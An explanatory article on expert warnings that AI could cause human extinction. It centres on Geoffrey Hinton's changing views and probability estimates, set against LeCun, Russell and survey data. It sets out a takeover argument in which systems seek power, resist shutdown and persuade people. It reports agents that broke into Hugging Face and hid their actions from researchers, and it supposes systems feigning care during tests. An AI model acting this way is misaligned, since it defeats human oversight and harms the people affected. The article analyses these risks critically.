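# Expert warnings of human extinction from AI: how they arose and how much weight they carry

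## What the experts warn of, and who counts as an expert

Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, did much of the research that today's artificial intelligence (AI) depends on, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for that work. He is among the scientists who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, according to *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*, a report by the Austrian outlet News.at.

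Other leading researchers, including Yann LeCun, put the chance below 1 per cent. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that such an outcome is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", and in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) he calls fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive". NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that Hinton thinks it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1 per cent, though he adds that nobody knows how to make a reliable estimate. The two men know the same technology and have published together, so technical knowledge alone cannot explain why they disagree so strongly.

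The technology is the neural network, a program made of very many simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's output affects the next. The weights start out random, so the output is noise. To train the network, developers show it an example, measure how far its output is from the right one, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. They first train a language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, to predict the next piece of a text, and then train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Developers choose the examples and the measure of error, but they do not write the resulting behaviour, and they can only partly work it out from the billions of weights afterwards.

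### The argument in four steps

The warnings rest on an argument that most of its defenders would accept in this form:

1. AI systems may become smarter than people.
2. Training does not guarantee that these systems pursue the goals their developers intended.
3. Most goals make power and self-preservation useful as subgoals, that is, as aims a system adopts because they help with the goal it already has.
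4. Once a system has won control, people cannot correct it.

Researchers openly dispute the first three. Few contest the fourth as stated, but researchers disagree about whether any system could get that far.

People who expect machines to overtake humans often speak of superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some think it could arrive quickly, because AI systems would help to build their own successors. The general idea has support within the field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey, reports a combined forecast that gave even odds of unaided machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047. LeCun disagrees about how machines would get there. In a talk that Brown University (2026) summarises, he described language models as essentially a dead end and called for systems with a "world model", which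 can plan by predicting the results of actions. If he is right, the present systems will not become superintelligent, but some later kind of machine still might. A machine that plans would also fit the rest of the argument rather better than one that predicts text, although LeCun does not draw that conclusion.

The worry about goals is called misalignment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, describes one common form, in which a system follows the letter of its instructions but violates their intention. Hinton gave his own example in an *Atlantic* interview, reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), of an AI told to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide. He says a moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best method is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would understand that people wanted less carbon dioxide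 so they could live better. Greater intelligence may well prevent such misunderstandings, but a system can understand what people meant and still not act on it. Hinton thinks today's systems care mainly about achieving whatever goal they have, and he compares the later stage of training, which uses human ratings, to painting over a rusty car.

Even the people who work on this problem disagree about how hard it is to fix. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that developers would make it safe. In September 2026 he announced that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Loss of control here means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them.

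The claim about subgoals doesn't assume that the AI is malicious. A system that has been switched off cannot finish its task, and money, computers and access help with almost any task, so even a system with a harmless assignment may have reason to resist shutdown and gather resources. Sepp Hochreiter, an AI professor in Linz, rejects this argument. In an interview with the Austrian magazine trend (*KI-Forscher Hochreiter*), he says he sees no danger of extinction at all, because AI does only what people have taught it and has no will of its own. His objection does apply to some of Hinton's phrasing, such as the prediction in Fortune (2025) that a superintelligent AI will have a strong desire to survive. It is weaker against the argument itself, which assumes only that the system pursues a goal somebody gave it and is good at finding ways to achieve it.

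There is some evidence that systems do find such means. Hinton points to July 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had been instructed to exploit a software flaw. By his account, they also worked out how to collaborate and hid what they had done from the human researchers. The agents pursued an assigned goal by means nobody had requested, but this falls well short of showing that most goals lead AI systems to seek power.

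Hinton told the *Guardian* that humanity would get no second chance after an AI takeover, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, 2026). Grey and Segerie make the same point about any existential catastrophe, because nobody could learn from the mistake and build better safeguards. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited by Axios, today's systems are not capable of taking over. They would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

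The four steps end in loss of control, not necessarily extinction, so a person can expect AI to take over and also expect most people to survive. Hinton told the BBC that an AI could design viruses, carry out devastating cyberattacks and find "countless other ways" to get rid of people if it wanted to, but this doesn't explain why it would want to. People could also cause a disaster by deliberately using AI to make weapons, a possibility that doesn't depend on most of the argument. Figures for the risk from AI often combine deliberate misuse with loss of control.

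Because the steps form a chain, their probabilities multiply. If someone gives each step a 60 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the result is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13 per cent. At 30 per cent a step, the result is 0.8 per cent. Two researchers can therefore differ by a factor of two on every step and by a factor of sixteen in their final estimates, with one within Hinton's range and the other below 1 per cent. This is only an illustration, and Hinton and LeCun may not have reasoned this way, but it suggests that fairly ordinary disagreements about each step can produce a wide gap in the final figures.

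### What "doom" refers to

People in the field call a person's own probability of an AI disaster their p(doom), but they don't all mean the same disaster. Extinction means that all humans die. Existential risk is wider and covers any permanent loss of humanity's prospects; Grey and Segerie include a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. Permanent disempowerment is also an existential risk. It means that people survive, perhaps even in comfort, but permanently lose the power to decide their own future.

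Other thresholds are far lower. Forecasting tournaments often use the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity, which today would be roughly 800 million people. Most of humanity would survive that and could rebuild. Grey and Segerie also set the threshold for what they call catastrophic risks at about 10 per cent, but they count the people affected, not the people killed, so mass unemployment could qualify. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study in which 272 experts gave their judgements over three rounds, sets an even lower threshold. Its examples of a catastrophic outcome are more than a million deaths, about one person in 8,000, or a financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars, which a large enough cyberattack could cause without killing anyone.

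Time spans vary just as much. Some are a few years, some run to 2100, and some have no limit. Some speakers also attach conditions. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects three figures from people who work or have worked at AI companies. The table adds three others, including the result of a survey question that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reprints. Another is an answer Hinton gave on television, taken from NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026).

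| Who | Event | Time span | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton (NDTV Profit) | AI kills all humans | A decade | None stated | 10%, "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (Klainerman) | Extinction | A decade | None stated | Above 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly Google DeepMind and OpenAI (Klainerman) | Extinction | None stated | None stated | About 50% |
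| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (Klainerman) | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70%, reportedly |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No limit | None stated | Median 5% |
| 272 experts, 2025 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*) | For example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion lost | 2025–2030 | Business as usual | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

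Hinton's answer and the survey result can't be compared directly because the questions were different. On the BBC programme Newsnight, the presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton whether he saw a "greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans" in the next ten years. The survey's respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. Reporting the results as "Hinton 10, his colleagues 5" would therefore mislead readers. The survey question includes everything Derbyshire asked about, plus other outcomes and all later years. To be consistent, a researcher who answered 5 per cent must give 5 per cent or less, perhaps far less, to AI killing everyone within ten years. The gap between that researcher and Hinton is therefore larger than it looks, but nobody can know by how much without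 asking them both the same question. Derbyshire also supplied a number in her question, while the survey's respondents had to think of their own.

Williams's 70 per cent applies only if governments and companies do nothing. The overall probability also depends on how likely inaction is and how large the risk would be otherwise. If, for illustration, the chance of inaction is 50 per cent and the risk with regulation is 10 per cent, the overall figure is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 10 = 40 per cent. Without the condition, the forecast is much more alarming than the one Williams reportedly gave.

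### Four kinds of expert

Each part of the argument calls for different knowledge. The people journalists and officials consult as experts on it fall into roughly four groups. Some belong to more than one, such as Hinton, who became known for building AI and now speaks mostly about its dangers.

People who build AI systems know how fast the technology is moving and where it is stuck. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, counts this direct knowledge as the main strength of surveys that ask them. It also warns that researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential may be over-represented among those who answer, a distortion known as a selection effect. It is hard to say whether this would raise or lower an extinction estimate, because such optimism makes superhuman machines seem more likely and may make disaster seem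 less so. Experts also disagree with one another, even on technical questions. In a 2025 survey that the review cites, a quarter of the experts gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30 per cent.

Safety researchers study how training goes wrong, how to detect deception by an AI system and how to keep such systems under human oversight, so they are the people to ask about misaligned goals and the state of countermeasures. When Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems, he was describing something he knew first-hand. His figure of more than 10 per cent within a decade goes beyond that knowledge, because it also depends on what rival companies and governments will do.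 Selection is a problem here too, since people who already think the danger is great are more likely to choose this work.

Skilled forecasters usually have no special knowledge of AI. The best of them, known as superforecasters, have strong records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions resolved within months or a few years. They are good at judging from how often similar things have happened before, and at matching their stated confidence to how often they turn out right. These skills suit questions about institutions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports experts and superforecasters as separate groups, forecasters who expected governments to be slow in restricting dangerous models argued that states have usually regulated the use of a technology, not its release. Forecasters have much less to go on when the question is extinction,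 because there is no similar record for an AI takeover.

Scholars of technology and society study who builds AI, who profits from it and whom it harms. They can say a good deal about how companies behave under competition, how regulation fails and how claims about a new technology serve the people who make them. In 2023 Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research body, told ABC News that a lot of the talk of extinction was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis" (AI Now Institute, *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence*, 2023). She was judging the quality of a public argument, which is well within her competence, and she made the remark three years before the break-in at Hugging Face. Whether a neural network will pursue aims that its developers never chose is a technical question, on which these scholars have to rely on the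 other experts, who disagree.

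## How Geoffrey Hinton came to warn about the technology he helped build

By 2023, Hinton had worked on neural networks for about fifty years. Britské listy's *Objevili jsme tajemství nesmrtelnosti. Špatná zpráva je, že to není pro nás* (2023), a Czech version of a *Guardian* interview, quotes him as saying that he built his models to understand how the brain learns. For most of those years he assumed that the brain was the better machine. He stopped believing this in 2023 and began to warn the public about the technology.

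### An unpopular idea that worked

In WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), Hinton recalls that most people in AI and computer science at first thought his approach, neural networks, was nonsense. They believed that a system could not learn complicated things from random connections and needed a lot of built-in structure.

In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published a paper on backpropagation, a method for deciding how to change the weights in a neural network. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards, layer by layer, to calculate how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower that error. Other researchers had found versions of the method earlier, but this paper made it widely known. Heaven writes in *Erschreckend, wenn man das sieht*, the German version of an interview for *MIT Technology Review*, that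 almost all deep neural networks now depend on it.

Computers took another quarter of a century to become fast enough. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network in an annual image-recognition contest. Its five best guesses missed the right label for about 15 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. Fakti.bg's *Geoffrey Hinton* recounts that Google bought their company for 44 million dollars, and Hinton worked there from 2013 to 2023. He received the Turing Award in 2018 and the Nobel Prize in 2024.

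Hinton therefore has some reason to trust his own judgement when most of his field disagrees with him. But he could settle his early claim that a method would work by building a network and testing it, and he has no such test for his warning about extinction.

### Danger, but not before 2070

Hinton was already pessimistic about AI by 2015. *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* article published that year by the journalist Raffi Khatchadourian, describes a conversation between Hinton and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had written a book about superintelligence. Hinton said he expected general AI "no sooner than 2070". Bostrom had said that some people thought the danger would more or less take care of itself and others thought managing it was hopeless, and Hinton put himself in the second group. He expected political systems to use the technology to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked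 why he did the research anyway, Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

In 2015 Hinton already expected things to go badly, though the harm he described was 55 years away and would be done by governments. In May 2023 he told the *Guardian* that he used to think machines would overtake people in 30 to 50 years, but now expected the critical time in 5 to 20 years. That means between 2028 and 2043, which is 27 to 42 years earlier than the date he had given Bostrom. He was still very unsure, and would not rule out a year or two, or a hundred years.

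### Why he decided that digital minds might be better

Hinton gave part of the reasoning behind this change in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, a technical paper he released in December 2022, while he still worked at Google. Most of the paper describes a way to train networks without backpropagation, which requires exact knowledge of what every part of the network computed on the way to the output. Nobody has shown convincingly how a brain could use backpropagation. Hinton's alternative runs the network forwards twice, once on real data and once on false data, such as a picture of a digit with the wrong label. Each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the false. The new method got about 1.4 per cent wrong on a standard set of handwritten digits, about the same as backpropagation, but it needed more training. It did slightly worse than backpropagation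 on several of the other small problems in the paper.

Towards the end Hinton explains why such a method might be useful. In an ordinary computer, the program is separate from the machine. Any suitable chip can run it and get the same result, so what a network has learned survives when a chip breaks. Making chips behave identically takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing. A cheaper, less regular device could learn to exploit its own quirks, but its weights would then be useless on any other device, and its knowledge would be lost when it failed. Hinton calls this "mortal computation".

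Brains are mortal in this sense. Each person's neurons connect differently, so one person's connection strengths would not work in another person's brain. The advantage is that a brain runs on about 30 watts.

The paper gives low energy use as a good reason to pursue mortal computers. A few months later, Hinton was more impressed by the advantages they lack. He told the *Guardian* that he had been trying to work out how the brain might implement backpropagation. He had come to think that perhaps it doesn't, and that the large models might be much better than the brain.

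What a mortal computer gives up is the ability to pool knowledge. Suppose developers make 1,000 identical copies of a network and give each copy a different thousandth of the training text. Each copy calculates how it would change every weight after reading its own share. The training software then averages the results, and every copy makes the same change:

change to a weight = (change from copy 1 + change from copy 2 + … + change from copy 1,000) ÷ 1,000

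The copies are identical again, and each has learned something from all of the text although it processed only a small part. The averaging works because each weight does the same job in every copy, whereas two brains have no matching weights to average.

People have to use language instead. A teacher says something, and the student's brain gradually changes until the student would say something similar. In his lectures, Hinton roughly estimates that a sentence carries 100 bits of information, while copies of a network with a trillion weights exchange a trillion numbers every time they share. Even if each number counts as a single bit, one exchange carries as much information as ten billion sentences.

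The comparison is fair about capacity, but it exaggerates how much the copies learn from one another. Many of the changes they exchange are tiny or nearly the same. A 100-bit sentence can also convey a lot because the listener already knows so much. Hearing "the bridge is closed" may change someone's plans for the whole day. Developers also normally keep a chatbot's weights fixed while the public uses it, so one copy does not learn what a user has just told another. Copies pool what they learn mainly during training, where this is routine and helps explain how a single model can take in far more text than any person could read.

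Hinton also ranked digital intelligence higher because of how much knowledge it fits into each connection. *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'* (Hogg, 2023) reports that, in an interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, he compared the roughly 100 trillion connections in a human brain with about a trillion in the largest chatbots. The chatbots nevertheless hold far more facts, so he concluded that they have a better way of getting knowledge into each connection. This assumes that a weight in a chatbot is comparable to a connection between neurons. It also counts only the kind of knowledge that chatbots have, while a brain uses many of its connections to see, walk and handle objects.

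He was also struck by what the models could do. Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, and "that shocked me", he told Ben Lazarus of *The Spectator*. To explain a new joke, a system has to notice what the listener expects and how the punchline upsets it. Many people had thought a program that predicts text couldn't do this. OpenAI's GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and he told Heaven it had made him realise that machines were on track to become much smarter than he had thought. According to Fortune (2023), he also argued that such a model, once trained, can learn new things very quickly. That went against the long-standing criticism that neural networks needed far more examples than people did. He called the result "a new and better form of intelligence".

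### From faster learning to danger

The most serious technical objection to Hinton's inference is that weight sharing explains how a system could acquire a great deal of knowledge, but not why it would act against people. A network that combined what a million copies had learned might simply be very good at answering questions.

Hinton's warning rests partly on an argument about subgoals. In May 2023 he described to the BBC a "nightmare scenario" in which a bad actor such as Vladimir Putin gave robots the ability to create their own subgoals. He said the robots might eventually conclude that they needed more power (Fortune, 2023). At the time he presented giving robots this ability as something a reckless ruler might do. AI companies now sell agents that break a task into steps by themselves, and Hinton cites the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 as a sign of where that leads.

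Hinton's point about learning speed also bears on whether people could stop such a system. In der Freitag's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a German version of another *Guardian* interview from May 2023, he says he knows of no case in which less intelligent things controlled more intelligent ones. He asks readers to imagine something as far ahead of people as people are ahead of frogs. He says keeping it off the internet would not be enough, because as long as it could talk to people, it could persuade them to act for it.

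So his answer to the objection depends on a second argument, which weight sharing does little to support. Weight sharing makes superintelligence more likely, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would want power. The comparison with frogs is also weaker than it sounds. Humans and frogs both evolved to look after themselves and their offspring, and frogs had no part in designing humans, whereas developers do have a part in designing AI systems, even if they don't fully control what a trained network ends up pursuing. That leaves considerable room for disagreement about how dangerous a very fast learner would be.

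In 2023 Hinton also told the *Guardian* that the technology might stall, because language models that had consumed every document on the web might not get much further without access to people's private data. But in a CBS interview in April 2025, he said AI had developed even faster than he expected, partly because of agents (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*).

### Leaving Google

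The *New York Times* first reported on 1 May 2023 that Hinton had left Google. To correct an impression the story gave, he soon wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had acted very responsibly. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, which reports the correction, adds that many Google employees had recently told Bloomberg of "ethical lapses" in the company's AI work.

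He had given Heaven much the same explanation four days before the announcement. He said that as long as Google paid him, he could not discuss safety without thinking about the company's business. He also had more ordinary reasons, which he calls "complicated" in The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, where he mentions that he was 75 and found the technical details harder to remember. He wanted to praise Google too, and thought people would be more likely to believe his praise once he had left.

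The resignation makes it hard to dismiss his warnings as marketing for his employer, though it has no bearing on whether they are correct.

Hinton's feelings about his own role have also changed. In 2023 he told *The Spectator* that he had no real regrets, because until recently the benefits of AI had looked great and certain and the risks distant and uncertain. He thought the decision to work on it had been wise at the time, even if it turned out badly. Two years later, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, he said he regretted having concentrated on getting AI to work without also thinking about safety, according to uncutnews.ch's *Der „Pate der KI“ warnt vor superintelligenten Maschinen*. In November 2026 he went further and told the *Guardian* that "it might be that we would have been better off never developing it", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing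 it'*. In a documentary from the same month he says he has a duty to use his reputation for this cause.

### His probabilities and dates

When Lazarus asked in 2023 how likely AI was to wipe out billions of people, Hinton at first didn't want to give a number. Lazarus pressed him, and he offered what he called a very sloppy summary of an idea from the philosopher Blaise Pascal: with two alternatives and very little understanding of what is going on, one should say 50 per cent. The problem with this rule is that the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Hinton's two were that AI kills billions and that it doesn't. Someone who knew just as much but listed four (mass death, survival without power, peaceful coexistence and AI that never gets that far) would have to give each 25 per cent.

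At a question-and-answer session in 2024 with METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Hinton said that on his own reasoning he actually thought the existential risk from AI was above 50 per cent. He did not usually say so, because other people thought the risk was smaller, and taking their views into account brought his estimate down to 10 to 20 per cent. He therefore lowered his best-known estimate a long way out of respect for his colleagues, even though he had been right about neural networks when most of the field was wrong.

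Hinton doesn't claim to have calculated the lower figure of 10 to 20 per cent either. He described it as a gut feeling on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in 2025. According to the uncutnews.ch article, he reasons that people are inventive and are still building these systems, so clever researchers with enough resources may find a way to make AI that doesn't want to harm people.

By October 2026 Hinton was explaining the number mainly by its purpose. In Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026), a report on his *Guardian* interview that month, he says that the point of giving numbers is to convey that the risk is serious, although nobody knows how serious. People would not get on a bus, he says, if they heard it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. News.at reports that at a press talk in Vienna he said the figure also means that people will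 probably be fine if they do the right thing. He rejected the label "doomer" and placed himself between deniers who put the risk at zero and prophets who put it at 99 per cent.

His timelines come from several of the same interviews. Krone's *KI-Pionier*, a report on the Vienna visit, gives his estimate that superintelligence is ten years away. On a 6 October podcast, he suggested that governments might have only a year or two left to prepare regulation, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* reports his view in November that humanity will find out within a decade, perhaps sooner, whether it can manage the risks. 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) reports his most specific forecast, that a serious AI accident will happen by the end of 2027. The table adds interviews with BBC Radio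 4 and CBS.

| When | What he was asked about or described | Time span | His answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Machines overtake people | 5 to 20 years | No probability | Britské listy |
| 2023 | AI wipes out billions of people | None stated | 50%, when pressed | Lazarus |
| 2024 | Existential threat from AI | None stated | Above 50% on his own reasoning; 10–20% after allowing for others | METR session |
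| December 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | 30 years | 10–20% | BBC Radio 4 |
| April 2025 | AI takes control from people | None stated | 10–20% | CBS |
| June 2025 | AI wipes out humanity | None stated | 10–20%, a gut feeling | uncutnews.ch |
| March 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | After superintelligence arrives | 10–20% | Fortune |
| September 2026 | AI kills all humans | A decade | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | NDTV |
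| October 2026 | AI causes human extinction | Coming decades | 10–20% | Infobae |
| October 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | None stated | 10–20% | News.at |
| October 2026 | Superintelligence arrives | 10 years | No probability | Krone |
| October 2026 | Time left to prepare regulation | 1 to 2 years | "Perhaps" | Huxiu |
| November 2026 | Humanity learns whether it can manage the risks | A decade or less | No probability | Știrile ProTV |
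| November 2026 | An AI accident comparable to Chernobyl | By the end of 2027 | No probability | 444 |

From 2024 on, Hinton nearly always puts the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, whether he is asked about AI takeover or human extinction, and whatever the time span. Takeover should be more likely than extinction, unless almost every takeover would kill everyone. Using the same range for different time spans is just as hard to reconcile. If the chance of extinction were 10 per cent in the first decade and 15 per cent over thirty years, anyone who survived the first decade would face a risk of only about 6 per cent in the next two (1 − 0.85 ÷ 0.90). Hinton could mean this, since he expects superintelligence within about ten years and thinks people will know by then whether they can cope. But it seems more likely that he uses one rough range to mean "a serious risk" and does not recalculate it for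 each interview.

This would also explain why the range did not change after progress that he called faster than expected, or after a break-in that he regards as a warning. The figure is therefore a weak measurement, but it shows clearly enough that one of the people who know the technology best considers extinction a real possibility, and he now asks people to take it that way.

The bus comparison is also limited because passengers lose little by waiting for another bus. Hinton told *The Spectator* in 2023 that there was no chance of a pause in AI development, because China would not join one. In the October 2026 podcast, he said that AI would not stop and that its value in science, medicine and education was too great to refuse. If AI development will continue anyway, a 10 per cent chance of disaster is mainly an argument for safeguards. Hinton wants companies to prove to an independent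 authority that a model does more good than harm before they release it, as makers of new drugs must do in the United States.

### AI as a mother

For two years after he left Google, Hinton said he had no solution. He told the *Guardian* in May 2023 that he wished he had something as simple as "stop burning carbon" to recommend. In August 2025 he made a proposal, which Fortune (2026) describes as giving AI "maternal instincts", so that systems would want to protect people and not try to gain power over them.

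In 2023 Hinton knew of no case in which something less intelligent controlled something more intelligent. By 2025 he had found one in a baby, which controls its mother because she cares about it, even though she could easily overpower it. He concluded that if people cannot hope to dominate a superintelligence, they should try to build one that cares about them. He repeated the comparison at the Starmus festival in Tenerife in October 2026, and said AI systems' commitment to caring about people would have to last even if they became able to change their own programming. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* reports these remarks and his warning that people would be "toast" without such care.

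The same month, he made more practical proposals in a Vienna lecture, "Is AI Like us and will it like us?" (announced in TU Wien Informatics, *Vienna Gödel Lecture 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton*, 2026). Companies currently train models on every kind of text, so the models can imitate any kind of person, including psychopaths, and the companies then try to suppress the bad tendencies. Hinton wants them to choose the early training material carefully, so that a model sees no bad behaviour until it has learned enough about good behaviour to recognise the bad. He also thinks companies should spend about as much effort on making AI kind as on making it intelligent.

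Developers could try this order of training and measure whether the models behave better. The harder problem is that if training does not reliably produce the goals developers intend, it does not reliably produce care for people either. The argument his proposal is meant to answer already raises this problem. A system could also learn to act caringly during tests without caring at all. A mother's attachment evolved over a long time, and nobody knows how to build it into a network. IBTimes UK makes the same point more mildly, calling the idea theoretical and saying that no method for it has been demonstrated. Still, the proposal marks a change in his thinking, since in 2023 he was asking how people could stay in control and he now doubts that they can.

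### How his earlier forecasts turned out

Hinton's best-known failed prediction is about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he compared them to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down, and said that people should stop training them. He said it was "completely obvious" that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

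Nearly ten years later, hospitals were short of radiologists. Steve Lohr of the *New York Times* reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55 per cent since the prediction, to more than 400. Deena Mousa wrote in *Works in Progress* the same year that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places for new radiologists. Hospitals had adopted a good deal of AI, and American regulators had cleared hundreds of programs for reading scans. But most of these programs look for one condition in one kind of image, and many do worse at a new hospital than they did in tests. Mousa also cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images and the rest on other work, such as talking to patients and colleagues.

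Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists together to interpret most scans within a few years, which would make radiologists much more efficient. His claim that he meant only image analysis is only partly convincing, because that narrower forecast would not have justified his advice to stop training radiologists. A hospital system that had followed the advice would now have a serious shortage of them.

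Hinton has also underestimated AI, so his radiology prediction doesn't show a general tendency to exaggerate that would justify discounting his estimate of extinction. In 2015 he expected general AI no earlier than 2070, and he has since said that progress was faster than he expected. He seems to have overestimated how quickly AI would affect a profession and underestimated how quickly the technology itself would improve. The radiology case is most relevant to how long a capable machine takes to change the world, because regulation, legal liability and the other parts of a job can delay its effects for years. An AI that was trying to take control would not wait for a regulator's approval, but it would still face other delays and practical difficulties. Hinton's record gives some reason to think that he underestimates such obstacles. This is only one case, however, and it is little evidence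 of whether a superintelligence would seek control in the first place.

Hinton's forecast for 2027 will soon provide another test. In the November 2026 interview, he compared the break-in at Hugging Face to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a partial meltdown at a Pennsylvania nuclear plant that frightened the public but released little radiation. He expects the equivalent of Chernobyl, the far worse explosion of 1986, before the end of 2027. Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI* gives his two examples, an AI attack that causes a massive power cut and an incident that paralyses the financial system for a week. He thinks people would recover from either, and that world leaders would finally take notice. According to 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, he repeated the prediction on Channel 4 News and said there was a "significant chance" that superintelligent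 AI would turn against humanity.

444 reports him saying that the accident may come this year or next, while Mediafax reports him saying that it will. He gave no probability, and he did not say how large a power cut would have to be to count, or whether an attack would count if criminals directed the AI. A week without a working financial system would clearly qualify. If 2027 ends with nothing larger than the break-in at Hugging Face, he will have been wrong about the timing again. Whether or not the accident happens, we would learn little about the risk of extinction, because people could cause a blackout with AI tools that have no aims of their own.

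## Other researchers who began to warn, and the statements they signed

Language models changed Hinton's mind about how soon AI could become dangerous, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was worried long before ChatGPT. In 1995 he and Peter Norvig published what became the standard AI textbook, which had a section called "What if we do succeed?" In 2014 he and three physicists, among them Stephen Hawking, warned in the *Independent* that the creation of AI could be the biggest event in human history, and possibly the last.

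Russell explained his reasons in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Engineers usually build a machine to pursue a fixed objective as well as it can. But people are bad at writing down everything they care about, so the objective leaves things out, and a more capable machine can do more damage to those things. The argument doesn't depend on neural networks, so Russell had less to revise after ChatGPT than Hinton did.

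His own research turned to machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot has a plan with a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it first gives her the chance to switch it off, she will stop a bad plan and allow a good one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A robot designed to pursue its owner's goals, but uncertain what they are, therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone. That reason gets weaker as the robot becomes more certain, or if the owner often makes mistakes. Developers don't train today's language models this way.

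Russell was a tenured professor and risked little by speaking out. His concern also helped him raise money. In 2016 he founded a research centre at Berkeley with several million dollars from Open Philanthropy, which funds work on existential risk.

Other senior researchers took the subject seriously at the time. In January 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of superintelligence, published *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, a reply to a critic who thought such worries looked eccentric. The reply lists Russell, Hinton, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind among the respected people who took such worries seriously. MIRI had an interest in making that list look impressive, and a researcher can take a problem seriously without expecting extinction.

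### Yoshua Bengio

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, read Russell's book in draft. He understood the argument, but it did not change his work. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that he had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were so much less competent than people that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He also expected human-level AI to work quite differently from then-current methods, which made it hard to see how anyone could design safeguards for it yet.

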